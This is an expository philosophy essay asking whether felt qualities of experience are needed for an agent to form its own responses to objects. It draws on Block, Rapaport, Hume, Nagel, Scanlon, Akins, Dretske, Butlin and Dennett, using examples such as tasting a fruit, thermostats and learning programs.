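# Whether an agent needs qualia to form its own responses to objects

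## Qualia, information and response: the terms of the question

Qualia (singular: quale) are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how honey tastes. Much of the philosophical writing about them concerns what they are and whether a physical account of the brain leaves them out. Another question is what qualia do. According to one view, they let a creature form its own responses to things, wanting some and refusing others, and information about those things could never do this by itself.

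A woman reads a complete chemical description of a fruit she has never eaten, which lists its sugars and acids, the compounds behind its smell, the firmness of its flesh, its temperature, and the light its skin reflects. All of this is objective information, meaning that anyone could state it in full without saying how the fruit strikes the person who encounters it. She then bites into the fruit and either wants more or spits the piece out. The question is what the bite added to the description.

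The bite may have added a taste, or it may have added pleasure or disgust, which are distinct from taste. Or perhaps it just started signals from the tongue to the brain that would have sent her hand back to the fruit even if she had felt nothing. Everyday speech often fails to separate these possibilities, as does some scholarly writing. The entry on qualia in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, for example, describes them as the reason people find some meals delectable and others repulsive. That is already a claim about what qualia do, and many philosophers would contest it. *The value of consciousness* treats the same fact as a puzzle. It grants that people eat what they like, but asks why it should matter to anyone what Marmite or honey tastes like.

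### Broad and narrow senses of "qualia"

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce brought the word "qualia" into philosophy in 1866. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four meanings of it. In the broadest, qualia make up what it is like to have an experience. Looking at a turquoise patch is a different experience from looking at a dull brown one, and qualia are whatever that difference consists in. It is hard to deny that there are qualia in this sense. Even Daniel Dennett, probably their best-known opponent, begins *Quining Qualia* by introducing them as "the ways things seem to us" and gives the look of a glass of milk at sunset as an example.

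The narrower senses of "qualia" add theoretical claims to the broad one. In the most common of them, qualia are intrinsic, non-representational properties of experience. An intrinsic property is one a thing has purely because of how that thing is. Mass is an example, whereas weight also depends on gravity. A non-representational property is not about anything. A painting of a dalmatian represents a dog, but it also consists of blobs of paint with their own colours and shapes, and qualia in this sense would be something like those colours and shapes. Dennett attacks a still narrower notion, on which qualia are also nonphysical, impossible to put into words, and known to their owner without any possibility of error. A person can reject all of this and still believe in qualia in the broad sense, so a philosopher who says there are no qualia may be denying only a narrower kind.

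The broad sense of "qualia" is enough for the example of the woman and her fruit. Her experience of the taste may have an intrinsic inner property, or it may just be the way her senses represent the fruit's chemistry. On either view, there is something it is like for her to taste the fruit, and we can ask whether she needed that to want more.

Representationalists, however, hold that what an experience is like is just a matter of what it represents. If they are right, the taste is information about the fruit, and the contrast between the description and the bite is between two ways of carrying information. The question still stands, but only if it specifies "objective information".

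Even a better description could not supply a flavour itself, which comes from tasting. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, gives the example of a winemaker's tasting note that lists peach, nectarine, melon and toasted nuts. The note describes the wine by what it resembles, so it helps only a reader who already knows those flavours. A longer note would only add more resemblances.

This may recall Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour inside a black-and-white room and then sees a red rose for the first time. But the argument over Mary is about whether she learns a new fact when she leaves the room. Some physicalists reply that she gains only an ability, or a new concept for a fact she already knew. Someone could accept either reply and still think the woman had to taste the fruit before she could want or refuse it for herself.

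### Experience and access

The word "consciousness" covers at least two things that the fruit case mixes up. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, named them phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness, and these terms are now in general use. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Block concedes that he cannot define this without going in a circle, and that anyone can only point to examples. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech, whether or not the state feels like anything. Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states.

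Block illustrates the difference with a pneumatic drill. Two people are deep in conversation, and at noon one of them notices that a drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. On Block's reading, this person was hearing the noise all along and so experienced it, but only at noon could they think about it, complain about it or shut the window.

When the woman bites the fruit, she experiences a taste, and the information that the fruit is sour becomes available for deciding what to do next. If she then spits it out, her response does not show whether she needed the taste or the information. Block's paper criticizes people who overlook this. They find a case where consciousness and some ability are both missing, and they conclude that experience has the function of supplying the ability. But access, the availability of information for such decisions, is also missing in those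 cases, and it supplies abilities of that kind by definition. Block allows that the loss of experience might cause the loss of access. He objects that people infer an unobvious function of experience from an obvious function of access without arguing for the step.

Rapaport's suggestion about what qualia are for faces this difficulty. He compares a red traffic light, which he sees, with infrared light that affects his behaviour without his sensing it. He can stop at the red light, or look around and decide to run it. The infrared would simply move him, with no chance to hold back. The comparison fits the idea that a felt quality makes a response one's own, but in the infrared case he lacks access to the information as well as feeling. A fair test would need light that he did not feel and could still take into account when deciding. Rapaport partly recognises this. He says that a being with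 free will but no experience would need some awareness of what was striking its senses, then adds that perhaps it would no longer count as a being without experience.

Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that Block mistook two necessary conditions for two types. A conscious state must have content of a kind that could be felt, and the system must access that content. If either condition is missing, the processing is unconscious. Phillips (2026) replied in *In defense of a distinction* that restating Block's two types as two conditions loses nothing, and that redefining a word cannot rule out experience without access.

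This section does not need to settle the fruit case. Mudrik and colleagues agree that the two concepts differ and that having access to information does not logically guarantee any feeling. The relevant case for the question about response is a system that can use information but feels nothing.

### The taste and the liking

Forti (2026), in *Qualities, subjectivity and spatial extension*, starts from two dictionary senses of "quality", which can mean a feature that something has or how good or bad the thing is. Forti uses only the first sense, on the ground that knowing what something is like is separate from the pleasure or displeasure that may come with it. The side of an experience that presents a feature (red, sweet, sharp) is its *sensory quality*, and the pleasant or unpleasant side is its *valence*.

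Sensory qualities may not separate cleanly from our responses to them. Beer is the standard test case, because most people have to learn to like it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out the problem, which goes back to Dennett. Perhaps beer tastes the same to the seasoned drinker as it did at the first sip, and only the reaction has changed. In that case the same sensory quality can go with opposite valences, so it does not fix a response on its own. Or perhaps learning to like beer changes how it tastes. Then the drinker's attitude is part of the taste, which counts against the idea that qualia are intrinsic. Most drinkers would probably struggle to say which happened, so introspection does not clearly favour either account. But even asking the question requires separate terms for the taste and the liking.

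Where one looks for an effect on behaviour depends a good deal on this. Forti gives sensory qualities a modest role. A system without consciousness can sort red things from green things, so the felt red seems to duplicate something the brain already has. He concludes that it has what he calls an accessory function, which is to carry what the brain has registered unconsciously into the conscious picture of the object, where a person can see, for instance, how far the red extends over an apple. If he is right, the sensory quality of the fruit is not a promising explanation for why the woman wants more. His study leaves out feelings and emotions, so it does not rule out valence as the explanation.

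Other writers attribute the push towards action to valence. *Consciousness at sea* describes two such views. For Birch, an experience with positive valence contains something like the command "get more of this!", and one with negative valence contains the opposite. Veit treats pleasure and pain as a common currency that lets an animal compare actions as different as eating and running away by their likely value to its survival and reproduction. Both views help explain why one bite should lead to another, but neither by itself explains why anyone has to feel the command or the currency. A process could in principle rank outcomes as better or worse for a system without any experience, which is called *unfelt evaluation*.

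### Functional role, and Rapaport's triad

*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* contrasts two questions about experience. Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Dennett asked, of any state that becomes conscious, "then what happens?" An answer to Dennett's question describes part of the state's *functional role*, which consists of its causes and effects in a system. Pain is the usual example. A cut or a burn causes it, and it causes the belief that something is wrong, a desire for relief, and some groaning. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is nothing over and above such a role. In the woman's case, acid on the tongue might cause the first taste, which leads her to believe that the fruit is sour and then to spit it out.

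There are two disputes about whether qualia have a functional role. One is about whether a quale can be defined by such a role. Two drivers stop at the same traffic light and both call it red, but one might experience the colour that the other would call green. It also seems possible that one of them experiences no colour but behaves as though he did. (Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that is physically just like a person but has no experience.) If a quale can change or disappear while the role stays the same, then the quale and the role are different things.

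The other dispute is about whether the felt quality has any effect on what happens. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, quoted in *Phenomenal consciousness*, thought that this kind of consciousness was "chronically unemployed", since as far as anybody knew our minds could do everything equally well without it. *What is consciousness and what it is for* points out that many proposals about the function of consciousness leave out the felt aspect. Those proposals therefore do not answer Fodor.

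Settling the dispute about definition does not settle the one about causes. Block gives the example of a computer that runs on water. An electrical computer could carry out the same operations without water, so water is no part of what defines the computation, but it still affects how the hydraulic machine runs. Qualia might likewise have effects in us without being part of the definition.

Rapaport turns the dispute about definition into three statements that cannot all be true:

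1. The mental is functional.
2. Qualia are mental.
3. Qualia are not functional.

There is a reason to accept each of the three claims. Functionalism, which holds that everything mental is functional, is, he thinks, the best theory of mind available. Qualia are private to the person who has them, which makes them as mental as anything is. And the traffic-light cases seem to show that no functional role determines which quale a person has. But the first two claims together imply that qualia are functional, which contradicts the third, so one of the three must be rejected.

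Rapaport's solution borrows from the philosophy of mathematics. Arithmetic requires the number 3 to come third after 0 in a certain kind of sequence, but doesn't specify which object holds that position. One construction in set theory uses {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} and another uses {{{∅}}}. The first set has three members and the second has one, but sums come out the same with either. He proposes that there are similarly qualia-roles, which are mental and functional, and qualia-fillers, which are not functional and might be patterns of neurons firing. On his account, two people whose colours are inverted relative to each other have the same roles but different fillers, and a state whose role has no filler is unconscious.

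The distinction between roles and fillers seems to repair the triad, though it leaves somewhat vague whether the fillers count as mental, which Rapaport regards as a matter of choice. It helps less with the woman and the fruit, because it does not settle whether the role her taste plays, between the acid and the spitting, needs a felt filler or whether an unfelt one would serve equally well. Rapaport says he has not explained why anyone experiences anything at all.

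### Three strengths of the conclusion

If the bite did add something the woman needed, and that was the felt quality, we can make three different claims about how strictly she needed it. Different evidence would refute each claim.

The boldest claim is that experience is *needed in principle*, so that no possible agent could form its own responses to objects without it. A response is the agent's own if it comes from what the object is to the agent, and not only from a reflex, an imposed rule or somebody else's instruction. A single coherent counterexample would refute this claim, even one that could never exist under our physics. For example, a creature that feels nothing might, in a universe with other laws, come to want some fruits and refuse others because of what they are to it. Zombies bear only on this claim. Philosophers who appeal to zombies say that they are imaginable and hence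 possible in the widest sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these philosophers do not normally say that the actual laws of nature permit zombies.

A more moderate claim is that experience is *needed in nature*, meaning that no agent could form its own responses without it under the actual laws of nature. A counterexample would have to be real rather than imaginary, such as an insect that felt nothing but still worked out for itself which flowers were worth visiting, in a way that met the standard for an own response. It would be hard to show that the insect felt nothing, since there is no generally accepted test for the absence of experience.

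The weakest claim is that experience is *used in us*, meaning that humans and some animals do form their responses by means of it, whatever is true of other agents. Similarly, Block's hydraulic computer uses water, although computing in general doesn't require it. Refuting the claim would require evidence about people. Suppose a drug removed every felt taste and all pleasure in eating but left the signals from the tongue intact. If people on the drug still acquired likes and dislikes for new fruits exactly as before, then people don't use the feeling to form those responses.

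If qualia are needed in principle, they are also needed in nature, but their being needed in nature does not quite imply that people use them to respond. The laws of nature might guarantee that any brain able to form its own responses also produces experience, much as any running engine gives off heat that does not turn the wheels. So even a perfect correlation between feeling and responding would leave open whether people respond by means of what they feel.

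## The argument that information alone gives no response

One argument for these claims starts from the premise that information alone gives no response. The fullest statement of it by a single author is *The motivational regress*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. The essay did not go through journal review, but it makes the whole argument from information to experience.

The "Planner" is the essay's name for the human ability to reason. It is a set of abilities spread over the brain, not a little person in the head, and it lets someone imagine outcomes, compare them and plan several steps ahead. Suppose the Planner receives the signal "Water reserves = 3%". It can work out how long the body will last and the shortest way to a stream, but the number gives it no motive to go there. Nor does the fact that the body will die without water, because so far nothing makes survival matter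 to the Planner. For each new fact, we can again ask why the Planner should care about it, and this regress ends only if something in the chain matters for its own sake.

The essay then considers other ways to end it. Evolution might have wired in numerical weights for food, drink and sleep. But weights that drive behaviour directly bypass reasoning and amount to an elaborate reflex, while weights that reach the Planner as inputs are just more data. A single overall goal, such as staying alive, looks more promising, and the essay grants that thermostats and chess engines run on such goals. But it argues that evolution could not have given us one, because it had to build reasoning on top of drives that animals already had and needed in every generation. Several separate goals would conflict, and something would have to decide between them. The essay concludes that the Planner needs signals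 that appear good or bad in themselves, and that these signals are what we call feelings.

The concession about chess engines considerably weakens the argument. If a built-in goal can end the regress without feeling, then the essay shows at most that creatures with our evolutionary history needed experience, and other agents might not need it. The essay also argues only briefly for its final step. It describes its story as purely functional until near the end, then reasons that the signals must be felt because unfelt signals would not motivate anyone. Someone who believes in unfelt evaluation will not accept that premise.

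### The five premises

Several steps in the essay could fail separately, so they are listed one by one. The version below is a reconstruction from several authors, none of whom states it in this form.

1. Objective information about an object is the same whoever receives it.
2. This information is compatible with any response to the object.
3. So if a subject responds in one way and not another, something further must relate the object to the subject.
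4. For the response to be the subject's own, this further thing must be what the object is to the subject, and not a rule imposed from outside.
5. Only experience supplies what an object is to a subject.

The conclusion is that a subject can form its own responses to objects only by means of experience.

Premise 1 depends on what "objective" means. Howell (2007), in *The Knowledge Argument and Objectivity*, proposes that a theory is objective only if nobody has to be in a certain kind of state to fully understand states of that kind. A theory of toothache that only people with toothache could fully understand would not be objective. Information that meets this condition doesn't vary with who takes it in. An animal that loves sweet things and one that hates them could learn the same facts about a fruit's sugar.

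Premises 2 and 3 go back to David Hume, who held that reason by itself never moves anyone to act. A source for premise 4 is *The value of consciousness*, which discusses Dennett's question of how nature got from creatures that do things for reasons to creatures that have reasons. Evolution has shaped the behaviour of every organism, so in a sense they all act for reasons. Some also act for reasons of their own, even when this makes them less likely to survive. A thermostat has no reasons of its own, and its reading would be the same whether or not the temperature was pleasant to it.

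Like the forum essay, the same paper supports premise 5, but only in a limited form. It grants that any of the abilities it credits to experience could in principle exist without experience, in a zombie or in a creature with a different evolutionary past. If premise 5 rests on this paper, its "only" can't mean "only, in any possible agent", and the conclusion is limited in the same way. Showing that experience is needed in principle would require a different defense of premise 5.

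### Two creatures and one fruit

Two creatures receive the same description of a fruit. It is high in sugar, fairly acidic and soft, and it smells faintly of sulphur. Both understand the whole description, but one eats the fruit and the other turns away.

Neither creature is mistaken about the fruit. Both have the same beliefs about it, including that it is sweet, so we can't bring back the one that turned away by correcting a false belief, as we might if it thought the fruit was poisonous. A longer description wouldn't help either, since both creatures would receive it and could still act differently. Because they have the same information, that information can't explain the difference in how they act. The explanation must be something about how the fruit relates to each creature, as premise 3 states.

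In premise 2, "compatible with any response" means only that the content of the information does not make one response correct and the others mistaken. A piece of information may still trigger the same movement every time in a particular animal.

*The value of consciousness* gives a rougher example from nature. A peacock's tail signals to a peahen that the male is strong and fertile, and to a predator that the prey has something easy to grab. Both animals approach, for very different purposes, and neither has misperceived the tail. One could object that they pick up different information from the same feathers. The fruit case gives both creatures one shared description to avoid this objection.

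The case supports the first three premises well, but they establish rather little, because they also hold for thermostats. At a reading of 20 degrees, a thermostat set to 22 switches on the heating and one set to 18 leaves it off, though both readings are correct. The "something further" is just the position of a dial. Any argument from these premises to experience therefore has to rely heavily on the other two.

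*How the Brain Makes Up the Mind* (Bruiger, 2018) supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment. A subject in a sealed, windowless chamber receives only streams of digital data and has a set of controls whose functions are unknown. Some combinations of data and commands end the game. The subject might begin by trial and error, then build a theory of what lies outside, and finally turn the theory into a virtual reality that is easier to use. At every stage, the data give the subject a reason to choose one control over another only because the subject has the task of staying in the game.

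Bruiger thinks animals are in a similar position. An event means something to an organism because it could affect the organism, which implies that the organism values some outcomes over others. He therefore accepts something close to premises 3 and 4, but he denies that evaluation must be conscious. A fly doesn't need to feel or think anything to dodge a swatter, since it's enough that natural selection favoured flies that got out of the way. The main dispute over premise 5 is whether this kind of evaluation could do everything that feeling does.

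### Information about the subject

The fruit case may seem to leave out the most useful information, which is about the creature receiving the description. An objective description can include facts such as "This will quench your thirst," which a doctor could check. If one creature was short of water and the other had just drunk from a stream, a complete description would include that. This difference in the facts would explain their different responses, and neither creature would need to feel anything.

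This is a serious objection to premise 2, and part of the reply does not involve feeling. A subject can have information about itself without realising who it is about. The American philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess, and eventually realised that the sack was in his own cart. Even if he had learned that the only bearded philosopher in the shop was making a mess, he would not have looked in his cart unless he knew that he was that philosopher. Likewise, the sentence "creature A is short of water" gives A no reason to look for a stream until A knows that it is A. A belief is enough to supply this missing information, so A does not need a quale for this.

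The rest of the reply is that the creature must still care about its thirst. *The value of consciousness* distinguishes between thirst's role in describing the body as short of water, or about to be, and its role in directing the animal to do something about it. A sentence about someone's thirst conveys only the description, so a creature that was indifferent to being thirsty could accept the sentence without acting on it.

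Adding a desire to the description, as in "you are thirsty, and you want to stop being thirsty", does not repair the objection, because a report of a desire is only more information. If the report is true, the creature will probably drink, but it will drink because it wants to, and it would have done so without the report. The other creature can fully understand the same report about its neighbour without coming to want water.

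So the reply saves premise 2, but it doesn't show that caring has to be a feeling, or what sort of feeling it would be. Suppose anger were literally a red mist, a tint over the visual field that showed people when someone had provoked them. *The motivational regress* points out that the tint would put no pressure on anyone to act. Yet its redness would be a felt quality. If the example is right, a sensory quality can leave a person as unmoved as a number can, so "experience" in premise 5 should mean valence, or at least include it.

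### Hume, and the view that beliefs can motivate

Some older people lose much of their sense of thirst. Imagine one who learns from a blood test that she is dehydrated. She feels no thirst but pours herself a glass of water. The fact that she is dehydrated seems to have moved her to act, and philosophers disagree about how.

Hume's answer, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), is that the fact moved the patient because of something she already cared about. On his account, reason does only two things: it works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers causes and effects. Arithmetic by itself moves nobody, and a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move us either if we are indifferent to both. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". The patient can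 work out that dehydration damages the kidneys and that water prevents this, but if she didn't care about her kidneys or anything that depended on them, she would leave the glass empty.

This is almost exactly what premises 2 and 3 require. It supports premise 5 much less, because Hume's passions are not always strong feelings. He describes "calm" passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, which we know more from their effects than from any feeling, and which people therefore mistake for reason. Love of life presumably moves the patient, though she may notice no feeling. Some later followers of Hume drop the feeling entirely. For the philosopher Michael Smith, a desire is a disposition to bring something about, and it need not feel like anything. On this view, a being without experience could have desires and act on them.

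Thomas Nagel rejects Hume's answer in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He separates desires that come over us, such as hunger, from those we reach for a reason, such as the wish to buy groceries after finding the fridge empty. Nagel agrees that whenever people act intentionally, we can say they wanted to do what they did. But sometimes this is true only because a reason moved them, and no separate desire had to come first. He applies this to prudence. A hiker who knows she will be thirsty tomorrow has a reason to pack water today, and she can act on it without craving anything now, because she understands that she is the one who will be thirsty. Nagel thinks other people's needs can give us reasons in a similar way.

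T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), uses thirst as an example. A thirsty person has a dry throat and believes that a drink would bring relief. She also judges that this relief is a reason to drink, and Scanlon attributes her motivation to this judgement. He thinks a rational person who judges that she has sufficient reason to do something needs no further desire to motivate her.

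Hume's defenders can point to people who seem to have the judgement without the motivation. Someone with severe depression may agree that she has every reason to get up, yet stay in bed. Nagel and Scanlon can answer that something has gone wrong in her case, and that a belief that sometimes fails to move people may still be what moves them the rest of the time. Examples like this probably can't decide the matter, because the Humean can always suppose a hidden desire and the opponent can always suppose a failure of rationality.

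If Nagel and Scanlon are right, premise 2 is too broad. A description could include the sentence "you have good reason to eat this". A rational creature that believed this sentence could not turn away without some sort of failure, so the information would not be compatible with every response. Denying that claims about reasons are objective would not help, since Scanlon holds that they can be correct or incorrect whatever anyone feels about them.

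A better response is to restrict premise 2 to information that leaves out reasons. A list of sugars and acids includes no claim about what anyone should do, and Nagel and Scanlon need not say that it does. But then the "something further" in premise 3 might be a judgement about reasons, and a defender of premise 5 would have to show that this judgement depends on experience. That is plausible for ordinary thirst, where the relief seems to count in favour of drinking because of how it feels. It is less clear for the patient's kidneys, and a person can keep an inconvenient promise without expecting to feel better for it.

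### Senses that report on the body

The argument so far assumes that information about the fruit starts out neutral and becomes significant later. This is reasonable for a written description, but perception may work differently. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, criticises the classical picture of the senses as instruments that record objective features of the world. She uses findings from neurobiology to argue that the senses are "narcissistic", meaning that what they represent depends on the organism's particular interests.

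The sense of temperature is her clearest case. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then puts both in the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer that did this would be faulty. But receptors in the skin respond to changes in the skin's own temperature, and the mix of warmth and cold receptors varies across the body. This makes sense if the system's job is to protect the skin rather than to measure water. Bruiger similarly says that colour vision is useful for telling which fruits are ripe and relates less directly to wavelengths of light or the reflectance of surfaces.

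If many senses work like this, an animal may never have a neutral report that it must then give significance. The first signal from the tongue might already be about how the fruit affects the body. The five premises would then describe the stages of perception poorly, but they were never meant to describe them, and they could still be true of what information can and can't settle.

Whether Akins threatens premise 2 depends on how we understand the signals. A defender of the classical picture can say that the skin detects an objective feature, though one that concerns the subject's own body, such as the fact that the left hand is warming up quickly. A physiologist could state this fact in full without saying how the warmth feels. The signal then carries information about the subject, and the reply about thirst still applies, since the owner of the hand still has to care. But Akins also suggests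 that signals of this kind may not be about anything in the familiar sense. If so, they aren't information of the kind premise 2 describes, and they might themselves be what relates the object to the subject. It also isn't obvious that they would have to be felt, since a sleeping person's body adjusts its blood flow and sweating to keep its temperature steady. Akins's view may therefore threaten premise 5 more than premise 2.

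### Why this is not the knowledge argument

The claim that objective information leaves something out also appears in Jackson's argument about Mary, known as the knowledge argument. Jackson used it against physicalism, but Howell thinks it has a different target, and his version is closer to the fruit case. In it, Mary learns all the objective information about the world, not only the physical information, from the screens in her room. When she leaves and sees red, she understands something further. So objective information is not enough for a complete understanding of the world.

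Howell makes the change because of a reply from the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland argues that if minds consisted of a non-physical substance called ectoplasm, and Mary learned everything about it, she still would not know what red is like. Adding a new substance doesn't help, so Howell concludes that the argument counts against any theory that claims to be both objective and complete, whether physicalist or dualist.

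Mary in her room lacks knowledge of what red is like, whereas the creature with the description lacks a response to the fruit. People can know what an experience is like without responding to it. A man who has eaten honey all his life can know what it tastes like and never have cared about it either way. Mary might likewise look at the rose, learn what red is like, and feel no wish to see it again.

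Howell imagines people who, on reading a description of a brain state, have the experience that goes with it, much as some musicians hear the music when they read a score. He argues that this would not rescue objective theories, because the readers would still understand the experience only by having it. Similarly, someone might taste a fruit on reading its chemical formula. If that person then wanted the fruit, this would not refute premise 5, because the formula would have led to the desire by producing a taste.

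Either argument can fail while the other stands. Suppose that unfelt evaluation can give an agent its own responses. Premise 5 is then false and the argument about response collapses, but Mary would still seem to learn something when she sees the rose. Jackson himself once held a view of this kind. He introduced Mary in a 1982 paper with the title "Epiphenomenal Qualia", which argued that qualia are real but have no effect on the physical world. On that view the taste of a fruit never made anyone take a second bite. (Jackson later gave up the knowledge argument.)

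If the knowledge argument fails because Mary gains only an ability, or only a new concept for a fact she already knew, experiences could still be brain states that affect behaviour. Such a state could be what relates the fruit to the creature that eats it. The five premises do not include the claim that experience is non-physical or that it reveals a new fact.

Another reply is that Mary could not know all the physical facts while she was in the room. If so, Jackson's argument fails, because it requires her knowledge to be complete. The reply does not affect the case of the two creatures, which requires only that they share a description, and that description can be as incomplete as any real one.

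## What makes a response the agent's own

Premise 4 requires a response to come from what the object is to the subject, not from a rule imposed from outside. Suppose a shopper buys olives because they are on a list her employer gave her. Most people would say that this is not her own response to olives. They might mean that she would have bought them whether or not she was hungry, that nothing that had happened to her with an olive led her to buy them, that she can't decide to leave them out, or that she doesn't care about them. Each of these reflects a different meaning of "own". Premise 5, which says that only experience supplies what an object is to a subject, is far more plausible on one of these meanings than on the rest.

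### Four senses of "own"

On the least demanding reading, a response is an agent's own if it depends on the agent's state and needs. A plant short of water closes the pores in its leaves, while a well-watered neighbour in the same sunlight keeps them open. Biologists sometimes explain such behaviour by the organism's agency. *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, by Desmond and Huneman, describes this agency as the capacity to react to changes in the environment in goal-driven ways. Biologists ascribe it even to bacteria and plants, which have no nervous system. Desmond and Huneman ask whether it is real or only a useful fiction.

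A stricter reading requires the agent's own history to have shaped the response. The philosopher Fred Dretske held a view of this kind, which Butlin (2022) illustrates in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the red pellets palatable, and comes to peck when its visual system is in that state. This link forms partly because the state correlates with red pellets, and for Dretske that makes the later pecking an action. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but an engineer made that link.

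Butlin thinks Dretske's test is too easy to pass, because AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs by comparing its guesses with the correct labels, would count as an agent. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to how one output makes later rewards available. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score, meets this condition because it could learn to make a move that earned nothing immediately but led to more points later.

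Requiring a history has an odd consequence for the "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that philosophers imagine forming by chance in a swamp. If it drank some coffee and enjoyed it, the enjoyment would not count as its own, because the swampman would have no past to shape it. Butlin accepts that the swampman would not be an agent at first. Anyone who thinks the enjoyment is already the swampman's own must be using "own" in another sense.

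That other sense might be that the agent can revise its response or weigh it against alternatives. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that reasons are the agent's own only if the agent can make mistakes and its reasons show holism, which means roughly that it can pursue the same end by different means and use the same means for different ends. Neither requirement demands the ability to combine any belief with any other in reasoning. For example, an animal might reason well about rank within its group but be unable to apply the same reasoning to anything else.

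A response might instead be the agent's own because the agent cares about what it responds to. *The value of consciousness* says that a camera records a scene without caring about it, and takes the same view of a simple program that learns from rewards. The program may maximise its total reward, but the reward has no significance for the program beyond the responses it triggers. The paper describes people and other sentient animals, in contrast, as "loci of concern", a phrase it borrows.

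### Six hard cases

The four senses often disagree about particular cases.

| Case | Depends on the agent's state and needs | Comes from the agent's history | Agent can revise or weigh it | Agent cares about the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | On its state, but it has no needs | No | No | No |
| Withdrawal reflex | Yes | No | Hardly | Not when the hand moves |
| Chess program | On its state, but it has no needs | Only if it learned to play | Moves yes, the aim of winning no | Disputed |
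| Diner with a guidebook | Her hunger affects whether she eats, not which dish | Indirectly | Yes | About eating well, not yet about the dish |
| Acquired taste | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |
| Addict's craving | Yes | Yes | Hardly | In conflict |

A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels the burn. The reflex serves a bodily need, but she didn't learn it and can't unlearn it. People can sometimes hold such reflexes back.

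A chess program weighs thousands of moves and rejects a promising one when a deeper search finds a flaw. Whether it has a relevant history depends on how it acquired its ability to play. People wrote the rules that older programs use to judge positions. Butlin says that such planners, which work from a model the programmer supplied, have little autonomy. AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself. In a 1985 passage that Dennett quotes, Dretske said that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to "membership in the society of rational agents". He later argued that nothing artificial could be a product of learning, which is hard to reconcile with AlphaZero.

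A diner orders the rabbit because a guidebook praises it. She considered the menu, and past meals may have taught her to trust the guide, but her order depends on the critic's liking for the dish. Butlin discusses a similar case in which engineers record how a reward-trained program plays a game, then train a copy to produce the same moves. The two would play alike, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the copy never learned what its moves were good for.

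An acquired taste does well on every criterion for a response being the agent's own. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, point out that a person may like only one of two wines with the same calories. Evolution did not set that preference, and learning helped to shape it. The drinker can still turn down a glass of the wine she likes, though she probably can't decide to stop liking it.

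The craving is a harder case for the argument about experience. It depends on the addict's bodily state, his own history produced it, and he feels it intensely. But in 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants the drug and also wants this desire not to move him. Frankfurt thought that such a person could truly say that the force moving him was not his own. If he was right, even a strongly felt response may not be one's own, so a defender of the argument can't establish ownership just by pointing to how a response feels. This doesn't refute premise 5, which says only that experience is necessary.

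### Dennett's question

Dennett put the problem of ownership in terms of reasons. His question about how creatures that merely do things for reasons came to have reasons of their own dates from a personal communication of 2020, which *The value of consciousness* reports. (This is a different question from "then what happens?", for which *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* suggests the name "Dennett's question".)

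Burns are dangerous, so there is a good reason to pull a hand off a hot stove. Natural selection favoured animals that pulled away from heat, and none of them had to know the reason. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales" and compares them to the centres of gravity that asteroids had before there were any physicists. *two kinds of purposive action* makes a related distinction between actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable and actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable.

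Dennett doesn't always reserve the phrase "having reasons" for the later stage. Rouse writes in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons* that Dennett, in his 2014 account, credits organisms with reasons for their behaviour even if they can't represent those reasons or give them to anyone. The question must therefore be about a closer relation between an organism and its reasons. That relation could be a judgement, as when a cook decides that a pan is too hot to touch. *The value of consciousness* instead explains it in terms of caring. It argues that the reflex alone would not teach us why we should avoid the stove, but the pain that follows makes us care about not touching it again.

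The paper's main evidence is that people keep pursuing things after the evolutionary reason for doing so has gone. Our ancestors often lacked food, so enjoying sugar was useful because it supplies quick energy. Where sugar is plentiful, people still seek the sweetness and may eat until it harms them or even become addicted. The paper concludes that the experience itself has become the goal. This is part of its theory that experience has intrinsic value.

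However, a behaviour that doesn't serve the purpose it evolved for is not necessarily the animal's own response. A moth that circles a lamp until it is exhausted also gains nothing from flying that way, and most people would explain this as a mechanism misfiring. The sugar eater seems to differ from the moth because she wants the sweetness, but saying that she therefore has a reason of her own already favours the caring sense. The paper also acknowledges that someone could usually find a later evolutionary benefit for its other examples, such as music or dangerous sports.

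### Bruiger's agent

Bruiger's account of agency starts from the question of whose purposes a connection serves. *Walking in the Shoes of the Brain* (Bruiger, 2018) gives the example of a tree whose rings show its age. The scientist who counts the rings, not the tree, connects them with years. An organism, by contrast, makes connections for its own purposes, and Bruiger thinks experience is one of the things it makes this way.

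Bruiger supposes that the brain has an executive function, which he compares to the head of a company who relies on reports from subordinates. It monitors the body and its surroundings, plans ahead, and takes over when established routines are inadequate. Experience is a summary that the brain creates for this executive, much like a virtual reality whose maker is also its user. The brain gives each quality its meaning by what he calls *fiat*, as a mathematician does by writing "let x stand for" something.

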